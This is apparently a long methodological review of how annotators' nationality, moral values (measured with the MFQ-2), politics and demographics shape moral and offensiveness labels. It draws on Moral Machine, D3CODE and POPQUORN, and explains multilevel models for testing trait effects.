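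Country can have a real effect even if personal traits have only weak ones. Two secular male graduates aged 25, one in Tokyo and one in Bogotá, could give the same answers to all six survey questions and still have grown up with different ideas about what the young owe the old. Respondents in more unequal countries favour executives more, but concluding from this that richer individuals do so would be an ecological fallacy, the mistake of treating a pattern between groups as a fact about the people in them.

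Standardised scores make the clusters look even further apart. They give every preference the same spread, so a 5-point range in choices about staying on course counts as much as a 20-point range in choices about saving humans. If the standard deviation for age were 0.05, countries with AMCEs of 0.40 and 0.60 would be four standard deviations apart, which looks like a deep cultural divide on a chart. A negative score on age means only that a country's preference for saving the young is weaker than average, but it looks like a preference for saving the old.

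Other rescaling has the same problem. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, used Moral Machine data to test whether language models take account of culture when deciding whom a robot should help first. They scored 117 countries from 0 for the weakest preference to 1 for the strongest. For saving more people, Japan scored 0.00 and the US 0.68. Ng and Kasneci stress that every country leans towards saving more, so Japan's score doesn't mean that Japanese players didn't care how many people died. Going by the ranges in the table above, players chose to save more people roughly 70% of the time in Japan and 77% in the US.

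A gap of that size seldom changes the label when a project takes the majority vote of five annotators. Five people drawn at random from a country where 70% of choices favour the young would produce a majority for the young 84% of the time, compared with 94% where the share is 80%. Country matters more when opinion is close to evenly split. The chance of a majority for saving women ranges from 50% to 76%. Both differences are much smaller than in the Pew results on homosexuality, where Nigerian and Swedish panels would almost always give opposite labels.

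### Who played

The players were self-selected people who heard about a viral website and decided to try it. According to the supplement, 70% were male, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues suggest that the players resemble the technically minded people who are likely to be the first to buy driverless cars, but nobody has checked this.

To test whether the imbalance mattered, the researchers reweighted the American survey-takers to match census data, a method called post-stratification. They divided people into 300 groups by age, gender, income and education, and gave more weight to people in underrepresented groups. Twenty groups had no survey-takers, but these covered less than 4% of the census sample. The results barely changed, except for the small preference for pedestrians over passengers.

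This is reassuring about those four traits in one country, but it can't correct for politics or religion, which the census data didn't include. It also assumes that 60-year-old women who played the game have the same moral views as those who didn't. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that assumption and did not repeat the exercise for the other 129 countries. That omission matters for the clusters because the people who find such a website may be fairly ordinary in one country and a small elite in another, so some of the difference between countries could come from who was online.

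Results for small countries are imprecise because their samples are small. The smallest country in the analysis had 101 players. If each played one session, they would have judged about 200 age dilemmas, and the margin of error on the country's AMCE would be at least 0.12 in either direction. That is wider than the whole range of national results for age, so chance could have put such a country almost anywhere in that range. The positions of large countries are much more reliable. The US, for example, had 448,125 players.

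### What happens when people can choose equal treatment

Bigman and Gray argued in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020) that the Moral Machine couldn't detect a wish to treat everyone equally, because it never offered that option. They asked 2,352 people in the US and UK how self-driving cars should be programmed. About half had to choose between two groups, such as killing men to save women or the reverse. The others could also choose to treat both groups equally. Of those forced to choose, 87.7% saved women. When equal treatment was an option, 97.9% chose it.

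In their reply, the Moral Machine researchers objected that the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. They suggested that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe the third option just as accurately and would surely attract fewer votes. Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection in a second study, where the third option was to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for it fell by 16 to 27 points on half the questions, but 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender and 84.7% wanted them to ignore social status. Lawfulness was the exception, with 53.1% preferring to save people who obeyed the law.

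The reply also reported new data from sliders that players could adjust after their 13 dilemmas to show how much each factor should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, equal treatment was the most common answer for gender and fitness, where preferences in the dilemmas had been weak, but not for age, species, number of lives or lawfulness. The two sets of answers clearly conflicted only on social status, where players had favoured executives in the dilemmas but asked for equal treatment on the slider.

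The sliders are weaker evidence than they look because each started at an estimate of the player's own preference, based on the forced choices just made, which could have discouraged people from moving it to the middle. Still, with both methods, most people rejected discrimination by gender, fitness or status when given the option. But on age, around 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted children and elderly people treated equally, while the slider settings leaned towards the young.

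Even Bigman and Gray's forced-choice questions didn't reproduce the Moral Machine's results. In their study 87.7% chose to save women, far more than the 65% or so in the Moral Machine countries that most favored sparing women. Gender probably stands out more when a question asks about it alone than when a picture also shows traffic lights and a concrete barrier. Changing the form of the question can evidently shift answers more than changing the country does. Bigman and Gray studied only two Western countries, so we can't tell from their results whether the wish for equal treatment varies between cultures.

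The same choice comes up when a project designs a labelling form. If annotators can only mark an agent's action as "violation" or "no violation", the results can't show how many thought it wasn't a moral question, an answer that Pew's surveys allowed.

A deeper objection is that a popular preference may not be ethical. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) warns that people's answers may reflect personal desires and prejudices instead of values such as equality and justice. Awad and colleagues don't claim that popularity makes a preference ethical. They note that German guidelines for automated driving prohibit distinctions by age, and they advise governments that adopt such a rule to be ready to explain it to a public that may disagree.

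### The 42-country follow-up

The same website offered three traditional dilemmas about a runaway railway car that will kill five people. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed the answers of 70,000 players, with at least 200 from each of the 42 countries. In Switch, a man can divert the car to a side track, where it will kill one person. In Loop, the side track rejoins the main track, and the car stops only because it hits the person there. In Footbridge, he has to push a large person off a bridge to stop the car.

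On average across countries, 81% of players would sacrifice one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries, although the levels varied. The original study found a similar pattern, with countries sharing the direction of a preference but differing in its strength. This isn't independent confirmation, though, because the players came from the same website. Among the roughly 20,000 who filled in a survey, 75% were men, 75% were under 32, and most leaned left and were not religious. Many Labs 2, an earlier project that Awad and colleagues cite, provides better support because it collected its own samples in 19 countries. People preferred Switch to Loop in 17 of them, although the difference was statistically significant in only 11.

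The follow-up also gives a possible reason for the different levels. Players were more willing to sacrifice one person in countries where it is easy to form new relationships (correlations of 0.56 to 0.67 across 23 countries). The proposed explanation is that people who endorse such sacrifices seem less trustworthy, which hurts them more where friends are hard to replace. The correlations reached 0.95 among Asian countries, but the reported significance levels imply a sample of only about six countries.

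Comparisons between East and West often compare the US with China or Japan. The follow-up found that this exaggerates the difference, because Americans are among the Westerners most willing to sacrifice one person, while Chinese and Japanese players are among the least willing in Asia. A project that recruited only American and Chinese annotators to represent the two regions could also exaggerate the difference.

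## How to measure annotators' moral values and link them to their labels

A project can measure annotators' moral values directly with the MFQ-2, a 36-item questionnaire, instead of guessing them from country or politics. People who score higher on care or purity tend to find the same comments more offensive, but the link is weak and explains very little of why individuals disagree.

### The MFQ-2

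For *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Atari, Haidt and colleagues tested 116 statements on people in the US, India, Iran, Ecuador and China, and discarded those that worked badly. They then gave 50 statements, in local languages, to about 205 people in each of 19 other countries, and kept the best six for each moral concern.

Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well). Their score on a concern is the average of their ratings of its six statements. The table shows a sample statement for each concern and the countries with the lowest and highest average scores.

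| Concern | What it covers | Sample statement | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Avoiding harm to others | "We should all care for people who are in emotional pain." | 3.03 (Japan) | 4.38 (Egypt) |
| Equality | Equal treatment and outcomes | "Our society would have fewer problems if people had the same income." | 2.27 (Japan) | 3.56 (Egypt) |
| Proportionality | Reward according to contribution | "I think people who are more hardworking should end up with more money." | 3.14 (Japan) | 4.37 (Egypt) |
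| Loyalty | Standing by one's group | "It upsets me when people have no loyalty to their country." | 2.66 (Japan) | 4.42 (Egypt) |
| Authority | Respect for leaders and traditions | "I think obedience to parents is an important virtue." | 2.67 (Japan) | 4.21 (Nigeria) |
| Purity | Avoiding bodily and spiritual degradation | "I believe chastity is an important virtue." | 2.51 (Ireland) | 4.19 (Egypt) |

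The first questionnaire had 30 items. For half of them, respondents rated how relevant a consideration was to their moral judgments, and for the other half, how much they agreed with a statement. Answers to items on the same foundation were often only weakly correlated, especially outside WEIRD countries, which made the scores unreliable. It also gave a single score for fairness. Splitting that score into equality and proportionality was worthwhile, because the two had an average correlation of only 0.21 in the 19 countries.

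Researchers disagree about how well the old version of the questionnaire works across cultures. Atari and colleagues cite a 27-country test in which its five-part structure did not hold. Using a shorter form, Doğruyol and colleagues found in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* (2019) that the structure held across 30 societies. Atari and colleagues object that this analysis grouped the societies into just two blocs, WEIRD and non-WEIRD.

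### Comparing scores between countries

Comparing national averages is risky even with the new version, because a person's answer depends on the statement as well as on the moral concern behind it. Psychologists write this as

$$x = \tau + \lambda f + \varepsilon$$

where $x$ is the answer, $f$ is how strongly the person holds the concern, $\lambda$ is how closely the answer tracks the concern, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The intercept $\tau$ is the answer to expect from someone for whom $f$ is zero. If $\tau$ is higher in one country than another, two people who care equally about purity will give different answers. A questionnaire on which $\tau$ and $\lambda$ are the same everywhere has measurement invariance.

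Each concern has 114 intercepts, one for each of its six statements in each of 19 countries. Atari and colleagues treated a concern as comparable between countries if no more than 25% of its intercepts deviated from those in other countries. Purity failed with 39.5%, and loyalty only just passed with 24.6%. The least comparable purity statement was that people should treat the human body "like a temple".

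Egypt has the highest average on five of the six concerns, and Japan has the lowest on five. Egyptians score highest on both equality and proportionality, although the first favours equal incomes and the second favours paying hard workers more. They may hold all these values more strongly, or they may be more willing to choose high numbers. Passing the test doesn't rule out the second explanation, because a habit that raises every answer by the same amount looks exactly like a stronger concern. Comparing annotators with others from their own country is safer, since it cancels out anything that shifts the whole country's answers.

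Adding the six scores into an "individualising" total and a "binding" total is also hard to justify. Atari and colleagues examined which concerns rise and fall together, and all six formed a single cluster in 16 of the 19 countries. Care and equality separated from the rest only in Ireland and New Zealand. Among more than 1,000 trainee teachers in Ghana, Wild and colleagues likewise found support for the six concerns but little for the two broader groups.

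Projects that work in other languages should check that the translation has been tested. *The Spanish moral foundations questionnaire-2* (Magallares, Frisari and Catena-Fernández, 2026) reports adequate reliability for a Spanish version. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (Musa, Müller and Hopp, 2026) reports that no validated German version existed in March 2026.

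### Offensive comments in 21 countries

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) ran the main study linking MFQ-2 scores to labels, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*. They recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, and asked each person to rate how offensive 35 online comments were. They mixed in five harmless comments and dropped anyone who rated one as offensive. Participants then took the MFQ-2.

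The ratings and questionnaire scores make up a dataset called D3CODE, in which at least three people from each region rated each of 4,554 comments. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) picked half of the comments from those likely to divide people, judging by earlier annotators' labels. Another 40% mention a group defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion, and 10% contain moral language. The study therefore probably overstates how much people disagree about ordinary online comments.

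On a scale starting at 0 ("not offensive at all"), the average rating was 1.19 in the Arab region and 1.13 in Latin America, but 0.80 in both Oceania and the Sinosphere (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam). Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. The three exceptions were sub-Saharan Africa and the Indian region, Western Europe and North America, and Oceania and the Sinosphere. The regional differences remained after adjusting for age, gender or social status.

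As in the Moral Machine experiment, a difference can be statistically clear but small. The largest gap in the averages, 0.39 points, is less than a third of the standard deviation of individual ratings. The Arab and Sinosphere averages are both close to the bottom of the scale, so annotators in these regions differ in how often or how strongly they object to a minority of comments.

Half the participants saw a definition of "extremely offensive" language, roughly profanity or very rude language meant to insult a person or group. Regional differences were smaller among these participants but didn't disappear. The F statistic, which compares the variation between regions with what chance would produce, was 15.22 with the definition and 18.95 without it, though this comparison isn't a direct test of the definition's effect. The definition covered only the top of the scale, so annotators still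 had to decide for themselves what counts as slightly offensive.

### Individuals differ far more than countries

Davani and colleagues found that differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9% for country and 0.7% for region. The remaining 57% comes from other sources, including the comments themselves. If the standard deviation of single ratings is about 1.3, these shares mean that individuals typically differ from their country's average by about 0.8 points, countries from their region's average by about 0.2, and regions from the overall average by about 0.1.

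A project that recruits one person from each of five countries would therefore find plenty of disagreement, but most of it would be unrelated to country. To measure a national difference, the project would need many people from each country.

The Chinese sample's average rating was below 0.6, while the averages for Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina were all above 1.2. Davani and colleagues suggest this could reflect Chinese norms about language or an unusual group of participants. Two-thirds of the 176 Chinese participants were aged 30 to 50, a larger share than in any other country's sample. China also lowers the average for the Sinosphere, whose other three countries must together average about 0.9 or more.

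The regional differences remained when the researchers left China out. Participants from countries culturally closer to the US tended to give lower ratings, but this link was significant only without the Chinese data (p = 0.005, compared with 0.18 with them). Without China, ratings fell by an estimated 1.54 points per unit of cultural similarity. Egypt, the most distant country for which Atari and colleagues give a figure, is only 0.23 units from the US, so the predicted gap between the two countries is about 0.36 points.

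Language also complicates the results. The study was entirely in English, and participants had to report that they read and wrote it well, so the Egyptian and Chinese samples exclude most Egyptians and Chinese. Participants could also mark a comment as one they did not understand. Davani and colleagues report that people in North America, Western Europe and Oceania did this for about 6% of comments, compared with 2% in the Sinosphere and sub-Saharan Africa. Americans probably understand English comments at least as well as Chinese readers do, so less fluent readers may have guessed, or not noticed that they had missed something. Someone who misses an insult will probably rate the comment as harmless, which could explain part of the low Chinese average. But missed insults can't fully explain how second-language readers rated comments, since Latin American and Arab participants gave the highest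 ratings.

Annotators in different regions gave some comments opposite labels. One commenter asked whether Americans' growing support for adultery, abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. Annotators in the Arab, Indian, Latin American and North American regions labelled the comment offensive, and those in the other four did not. But with as few as three annotators per region, these labels are weak evidence of what people in each region think.

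The D3CODE paper also tested whether people with similar moral values label alike. The researchers sorted participants into six clusters by their MFQ-2 scores and compared agreement within each cluster to agreement with outsiders, then did the same for regions. Six of the eight regions agreed significantly more among themselves than with outsiders, but only one of the six moral clusters did. Agreement was low everywhere, at 0.09 to 0.14 within regions, where 1 would be perfect. Sorting annotators by moral profile was therefore no better than sorting them by region for finding people who would give the same labels.

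### Do moral values explain the regional differences?

Annotators from different regions could label differently because they hold different moral values, or for some other reason, such as norms about swearing. Researchers use mediation analysis to estimate how much of the difference is explained by a third factor, called the mediator, which here is moral values.

Suppose annotators in region A rate comments 0.30 points higher than those in region B, and also score 0.5 points higher on care. Suppose too that, within each region, one extra point of care goes with a rating 0.14 points higher. Care then carries 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.07 points of the gap, and 0.23 points remain unexplained. In general,

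$$c = c' + ab$$

where $c$ is the total difference, $a$ is the difference in the mediator, $b$ is the effect of the mediator on ratings, and $c'$ is what remains. The product $ab$ is the part the mediator carries.

Davani and colleagues tested each of the six concerns separately and found significant mediation for care (−0.034) and purity (−0.007). Both effects remained when they excluded China. The figures are difficult to interpret, though they look very small next to regional gaps of up to 0.39 points. A mediation effect normally compares two groups, but the paper gives one figure per concern for all eight regions without saying which ones it compares, so the minus signs don't mean that people who score higher on care take less offence.

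Calling the result causal requires strong assumptions. Religion might affect both a person's purity score and their reaction to a comment about God's law. A habit of choosing high numbers would raise both the questionnaire scores and the ratings, although the harmless test comments should have caught the most extreme cases. Reading 35 unpleasant comments before the questionnaire could also make people report more concern about suffering. Researchers could check this in a new study by giving half the annotators the questionnaire first.

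Testing the concerns one at a time is also a problem because, in most countries, people who score high on one concern tend to score high on the others. Some of purity's apparent effect could therefore come from authority or loyalty.

Davani and colleagues then separated each person's care score into a national and a personal part:

$$\text{Care}_i = \text{Care}_c + (\text{Care}_i - \text{Care}_c)$$

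Here $\text{Care}_i$ is person $i$'s score and $\text{Care}_c$ is the average in that person's country. An Egyptian who scores 4.8 in a country that averages 4.4 has a personal deviation of 0.4. The researchers did the same for purity.

| | Change in rating per point | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Care, personal deviation | 0.14 | below 0.001 |
| Care, country average | 0.27 | 0.087 |
| Purity, personal deviation | 0.05 | below 0.001 |
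| Purity, country average | 0.05 | 0.530 |

The personal part, which compares people with others from their own country, clearly predicts ratings. It is the more trustworthy half of the analysis because it avoids most of the problems with comparing purity scores between countries.

The results for country averages are not significant, but the estimate for care is nearly twice as large as the one for personal care. It is also very imprecise because the study covers only 21 countries. Its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.04 to 0.58. A country's average level of care could have no effect on ratings or a larger effect than personal care does, so a project shouldn't cite this study as proof that national values don't matter.

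The personal effects are well established but small. Within a typical country in Atari and colleagues' data, the standard deviation of care scores is about 0.75, so an annotator whose care score is one standard deviation above average would rate comments about 0.1 points higher. Since individuals typically differ by about 0.8 points, care would explain less than 2% of the stable differences between them, and purity well under 1%. Most of the 39.5% of variation that lies between individuals has other sources, perhaps tolerance for rudeness, experience of online abuse or habits in using rating scales.

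The effect also varies by region. Higher care and purity scores were associated with higher ratings most strongly in the Arab region, but with lower ratings in the Sinosphere. A correction based on the average effect would shift some annotators' ratings in the wrong direction. D3CODE includes each annotator's scores and ratings, which allowed a 2026 reanalysis, covered in the next section.

### Politics and attitudes to the subject

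Annotators' answers to questions about the specific subject being labeled can predict their labels much better than their general moral values do. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 US workers on Mechanical Turk to rate 15 social media posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts expressed anti-Black views, five were harmless posts in African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans), and five contained swearing. The workers also answered questions about their politics and attitudes.

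Conservatives rated the anti-Black posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.37) and less racist (−0.44). They rated posts in African American English as slightly more racist, but that correlation (0.08) fell just short of significance. They also found swearing somewhat more offensive (0.17), so, as in the Pew surveys, neither side objected more to every kind of content.

A second study by Sap and colleagues was closer to normal annotation, with 571 posts and six ratings for each. Conservatives rated posts in African American English as significantly more offensive and racist. Some of these posts also contained swearing or slurs, so dialect may not be the only reason. For anti-Black posts, the link with politics was no longer significant. The pattern is credible, but its strength depends on the posts and the study design.

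The best predictor in the first study was a scale of racist beliefs, which measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities. Its correlation with racism ratings of the anti-Black posts was −0.57, which means it accounts for about a third of the variation between annotators. The correlation is this strong partly because the scale and the task overlap. One of the posts complained about the lack of a "white history month", and people who think racial inequality is a myth are unlikely to call that racist. The study also averaged each person's ratings over five posts, which reduces noise and makes correlations stronger than they would be for single labels.

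A project on AI agents could similarly ask annotators whether bluffing is acceptable in business before they judge the van negotiation. Their answers would probably predict their labels better than their care scores would, but would not explain why they hold those views.

Race had less effect than the researchers expected. Black annotators found the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white annotators did, but the two groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of posts in African American English. Recruiting Black annotators might therefore do little to keep harmless posts in that dialect from being wrongly labeled toxic. Sap and colleagues suggest recruiting people who speak the dialect or know that its typical words aren't toxic.

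Annotators' attitudes may also carry over into automated tools. Sap and colleagues compared their annotators' ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector. On anti-Black posts, the tool's scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of annotators high in racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of annotators low in them (0.17), though the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.056). In the 21-country study, Perspective API agreed slightly more with annotators who scored high on care.

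### Demographics as a substitute for moral values

In *That is Unacceptable*, Lo, Araque and colleagues (2025) studied comments about "canceling", the public shaming of celebrities for what they did or said. Their 57 annotators, who were students, activists and researchers, took the original 30-item questionnaire and then judged YouTube comments about six celebrities, including J.K. Rowling and Andrew Tate. Lo and colleagues found no significant link between annotators' moral scores and their gender, age or role.

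This supports measuring moral values directly, but 57 people are too few to rule out a link. In a sample that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.26 to be significant, so one as weak as the worldwide correlation of −0.15 between conservatism and care, reported earlier, would usually go undetected. Lo and colleagues also left out nationality and ethnicity because their sample was too uniform (38 of the 57 were Italian), and they did not test religion or politics. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the links larger studies found between those traits and moral values.

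The annotators agreed moderately on whether a comment attacked or defended the celebrity (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50), but much less on whether the comment was acceptable (0.22). The dilemmas described earlier showed the same gap between agreement on description and agreement on moral judgment.

Lo and colleagues also sorted the annotators into two clusters, one of which put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity. Both clusters gave the comments an average unacceptability of 2.03 on a scale from 1 to 4, but their averages differed for individual celebrities. The cluster that put more weight on these values was harsher on comments about the television host Ellen DeGeneres (2.27 against 2.05) and more lenient on those about Tate (1.66 against 1.78).

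The researchers report significant differences between the clusters for four of the six celebrities. Their test treated every label as independent, even though one cluster had only 16 people who each judged about 35 comments per celebrity, so it overstates how certain the differences are. Still, as with party in the Pew surveys, differences in opposite directions can cancel out in an overall average.

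### Moral reasoning in a neutral task

Instructions to be objective don't keep annotators' moral views out of their labels. For *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), 637 people judged whether AI-generated images were harmful, choosing from reasons such as violence, sexual content and stereotypes. The instructions asked them to strive for neutrality. They also wrote 5,372 optional comments.

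The researchers used a language model to detect moral language, based on the six concerns in the MFQ-2. They found it in 24.4% of the comments, 7.0% of the text prompts used to generate the images, and none of the instructions. Annotators objected to images they saw as degrading or unfair to a group, and one called an image of a secretary "disgusting". Comments that mentioned care, equality or purity were associated with higher harm ratings. Mentions of care and purity, the two concerns that stood out in the 21-country study, were also associated with slightly more disagreement.

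The comments contain moral reasoning, but that doesn't prove the reasoning caused the ratings. Someone who has already marked an image as harmful may look for a moral reason to justify the choice. Comments were also optional, and a third of the annotators wrote none, so the 24.4% doesn't describe everyone's thinking.

Wang and colleagues also asked annotators how harmful they found the image themselves and how harmful others would find it. On a scale from 0 to 4, Black annotators rated harm to themselves 0.39 points higher than white annotators did (1.09 against 0.70), but the gap was 0.19 when the question was about others. The gap between women and men shrank from 0.21 to 0.08. Researchers who want to record group differences should therefore ask annotators for their own reactions, because asking them to predict other people's reactions hides much of the difference.

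## How to test whether a trait predicts the labels

If the women in an annotator pool rate an AI agent's conduct more harshly than the men do, gender may be the reason, or the pool may include a few unusually strict women. A useful test must distinguish between these explanations, but many published comparisons don't. When researchers allowed for variation between individuals, some differences by age, race and gender that had looked well established became too uncertain to rely on. The evidence is stronger for differences linked to annotators' concern for other people's suffering, and for some that appear only for certain items or combinations of traits.

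### Planning the comparison

The test has five steps:

1. Before seeing any labels, write down the trait, the kind of item, the direction of the gap and the smallest gap that would matter.
2. Have annotators from each group label the same items.
3. Fit a multilevel model, which gives every annotator and every item its own baseline.
4. Test whether the gap is larger for some kinds of item than for others.
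5. Check whether the trait helps to predict the labels of people whose answers played no part in fitting the model.

A hypothesis should be specific enough that data could disprove it, such as "Women will rate an agent's lies to customers at least 0.15 points worse than men will, on a five-point scale." "Gender affects moral labels" is almost impossible to disprove, because a study that tests enough kinds of item will find a gap somewhere by chance.

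When groups label different items, their labels may differ only because the items do. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) describes a hate speech dataset in which Hindu annotators seemed to react unusually to comments full of slang, misspellings and non-Latin characters. Maurer and colleagues attribute this to how the comments were distributed, since more Hindu annotators happened to receive those comments and mostly rated them as not hateful.

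### The model

For a gender gap in scores, the model is

$$y_{ij} = \alpha + \beta x_i + u_i + v_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

- $y_{ij}$ is the score that annotator $i$ gives item $j$.
- $x_i$ is 1 if the annotator is a woman and 0 if he is a man.
- $\alpha$ is the average score from men.
- $\beta$ is the gap between women and men, which is what the test is about.
- $u_i$ is the annotator's random intercept: how much harsher or more lenient this person is than others of the same gender.
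- $v_j$ is the item's random intercept. A lie about a car's brakes will get worse scores from nearly everyone than a lie about its price.
- $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is whatever remains.

The intercepts are "random" because the model treats them as draws from a bell curve centred on zero and estimates the curve's width. If each annotator had a free baseline instead, the model couldn't estimate $\beta$, because an annotator's gender is the same for all their labels and the baselines would absorb its effect.

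The remainder $\varepsilon_{ij}$ can reflect an annotator's lasting objection to a particular item or a temporary lapse, since the annotator may have been tired when labeling it. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) adds an index for the occasion to separate an annotator's stable tendencies from such lapses. A project can use that version only if some people label the same item twice.

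For a violation label, which is yes or no, the same terms predict the log-odds of a yes:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{violation})}{1 - P(\text{violation})} = \alpha + \beta x_i + u_i + v_j$$

### Why 4,000 labels can amount to 40 opinions

Suppose 20 men and 20 women each score the same 100 items. Annotators' baselines have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the remaining variation has a standard deviation of 1. The women's average score is 0.15 points higher than the men's.

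An analyst who treats all 4,000 labels as independent has 2,000 from each gender. Setting aside differences between items, which cancel out because everyone scored the same ones, each label has a variance of $0.5^2 + 1^2 = 1.25$. The standard error of the gap is then

$$\sqrt{1.25\left(\frac{1}{2000} + \frac{1}{2000}\right)} \approx 0.035$$

The gap is 4.2 times its standard error (z = 4.2), so it looks beyond doubt.

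But a strict woman is strict 100 times over. Averaging her labels removes most of the remaining variation and none of her strictness, so her average has a variance of $0.25 + 1/100 = 0.26$. With 20 such averages for each gender, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{0.26\left(\frac{1}{20} + \frac{1}{20}\right)} \approx 0.16$$

Now z is 0.9. If men and women didn't differ, a gap at least this large would still appear in about one sample in three.

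More labels from the same 40 people would hardly reduce the standard error, which would still be 0.16 if each person labeled 1,000 items. Spreading the 4,000 labels over more people reduces it a great deal, as the next table shows. In each design, 20 men and 20 women score every item.

| Annotators | Items each | Standard error | z for a gap of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 0.161 | 0.9 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.077 | 1.9 |
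| 800 | 5 | 0.047 | 3.2 |

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.15, the project would need about 180 people of each gender if each person scores 100 items, or about 210 if each scores 20. Scoring 20 items each would therefore take about 60 more people in total, but only 8,400 labels instead of 36,000. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, also advise projects on a tight budget to have each person rate fewer items and get more people to rate each one.

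A reader can also correct a published result that ignored annotators. If each person gave $m$ labels, and a share $\rho$ of the variation (leaving out differences between items) lies between annotators, the true standard error is larger than the reported one by a factor of about

$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

In the worked example, $\rho$ is 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2 and the factor is 4.6. The shortcut works for traits that stay fixed for each person, such as gender or religion.

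### What happened to the POPQUORN result

Pei and Jurgens's *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) reported some of the best-known evidence that annotators' backgrounds affect labels. For the offensiveness part of their POPQUORN dataset, 262 people, recruited to match the US population by sex, age and race, each rated about 50 Reddit comments from 1 to 5. Black annotators gave significantly higher ratings than the other racial groups, and people over 60 gave higher ratings than middle-aged people. Men and women didn't differ. Pei and Jurgens concluded that background plays a significant role and that datasets need demographically balanced annotator pools.

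Their model had a random intercept for each comment but not for each annotator. Maurer and colleagues refitted it with and without random intercepts for annotators. The table gives some of the gaps, with standard errors after the ± sign.

| Comparison | Comment intercepts only | Comment and annotator intercepts | p-value with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and Asian annotators | 0.18 ± 0.04 | 0.19 ± 0.16 | 0.24 |
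| Hispanic and Asian annotators | −0.41 ± 0.08 | −0.40 ± 0.28 | 0.16 |
| White and Asian annotators | −0.11 ± 0.04 | −0.10 ± 0.13 | 0.46 |
| Non-binary people and men | −0.23 ± 0.06 | −0.23 ± 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Aged 60 to 64 and over 65 | 0.20 ± 0.05 | 0.19 ± 0.18 | 0.29 |

All five gaps were significant in the model without annotator intercepts, and none were significant in the model with them. The gaps were nearly the same size in both models, but adding the intercepts made their standard errors about 3.6 times as large. By the formula above, this means that roughly a quarter of the variation within comments came from stable differences between annotators.

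POPQUORN has too few people in its smaller groups to show whether the groups rate alike. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between Black and Asian annotators runs from about −0.13 to 0.50, and half a point would be a large difference on a five-point scale.

The choice of comparison group also weakens the rerun. Every other racial group is compared with Asian annotators, who are few in a sample matched to the US population. The gap between Black and white annotators is larger, at 0.29 points, but the table of results includes no test of it. A rough calculation from the published standard errors puts the gap's uncertainty at about 0.1, so a direct test might well find it significant. Maurer and colleagues' main analysis did use white annotators as the comparison group, and no racial gap remained, but it estimated 455 effects at once with a method that shrinks weak ones.

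### Testing whether the gap depends on the item

Earlier sections described gaps that run in opposite directions and cancel out, such as those between Republicans and Democrats. A single $\beta$ would miss them. To look for them, let $z_j$ be 1 if an item involves a lie and 0 if it doesn't, and expand the model to

$$y_{ij} = \alpha + \beta x_i + \gamma z_j + \delta x_i z_j + u_i + w_i z_j + v_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

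Here $\beta$ is the gender gap on items without a lie, $\gamma$ is how much worse men score lies than other items, and $\delta$ is how much larger the gender gap is on lies. The product $x_i z_j$ is called an interaction. The new term $w_i$, a random slope, lets individuals differ in how strongly they react to lies.

An interaction of this kind can be easier to detect than an overall gap, because a person's general strictness cancels out when their scores for lies are compared with their scores for other items. If half of the 100 items in the worked example involve lies and people of the same gender all react to lies alike, the standard error of $\delta$ is 0.06, and an interaction of 0.2 would have a z of 3.2. If individuals' reactions to lies instead have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error rises to 0.17 and the z falls to 1.2. Leaving out $w_i$ therefore understates the standard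 error of an interaction when these reactions vary, just as leaving out $u_i$ does for an overall gap when general strictness varies.

### Traits and text in four datasets

Maurer and colleagues ran the largest analysis of this kind so far. They used POPQUORN, the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, the D3CODE ratings from 21 countries, and social media comments rated for toxicity. Together, their models covered more than 205,000 labels from over 8,000 annotators. They considered up to 19 annotator traits and over 300 text features, such as the number of slurs, the reading difficulty and the number of words with negative associations. They also included interactions between traits, and between traits and text features.

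With so many effects, ordinary significance tests would produce dozens of false positives, so the researchers used a Bayesian model with a horseshoe prior, a starting assumption that nearly every effect is close to zero. This prior shrinks weak or uncertain effects towards zero and leaves strong ones mostly unchanged. An effect "survived" if its 90% credible interval excluded zero. According to the model, this interval has a 90% probability of containing the true value.

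| Dataset | Annotators | Traits that survived alone | Some surviving interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPQUORN | 262 | None | Age and hateful words; gender and names of people |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 1,385 | None | Ideology and age; education and hedging phrases such as "maybe" |
| D3CODE | 4,309 | Care | Living in Egypt and age; living in China and valuing equality; gender and slurs about prostitution |
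| Toxic comments | 10,958 | Opinions about the particular comment | Importance of religion and wanting the comment removed |

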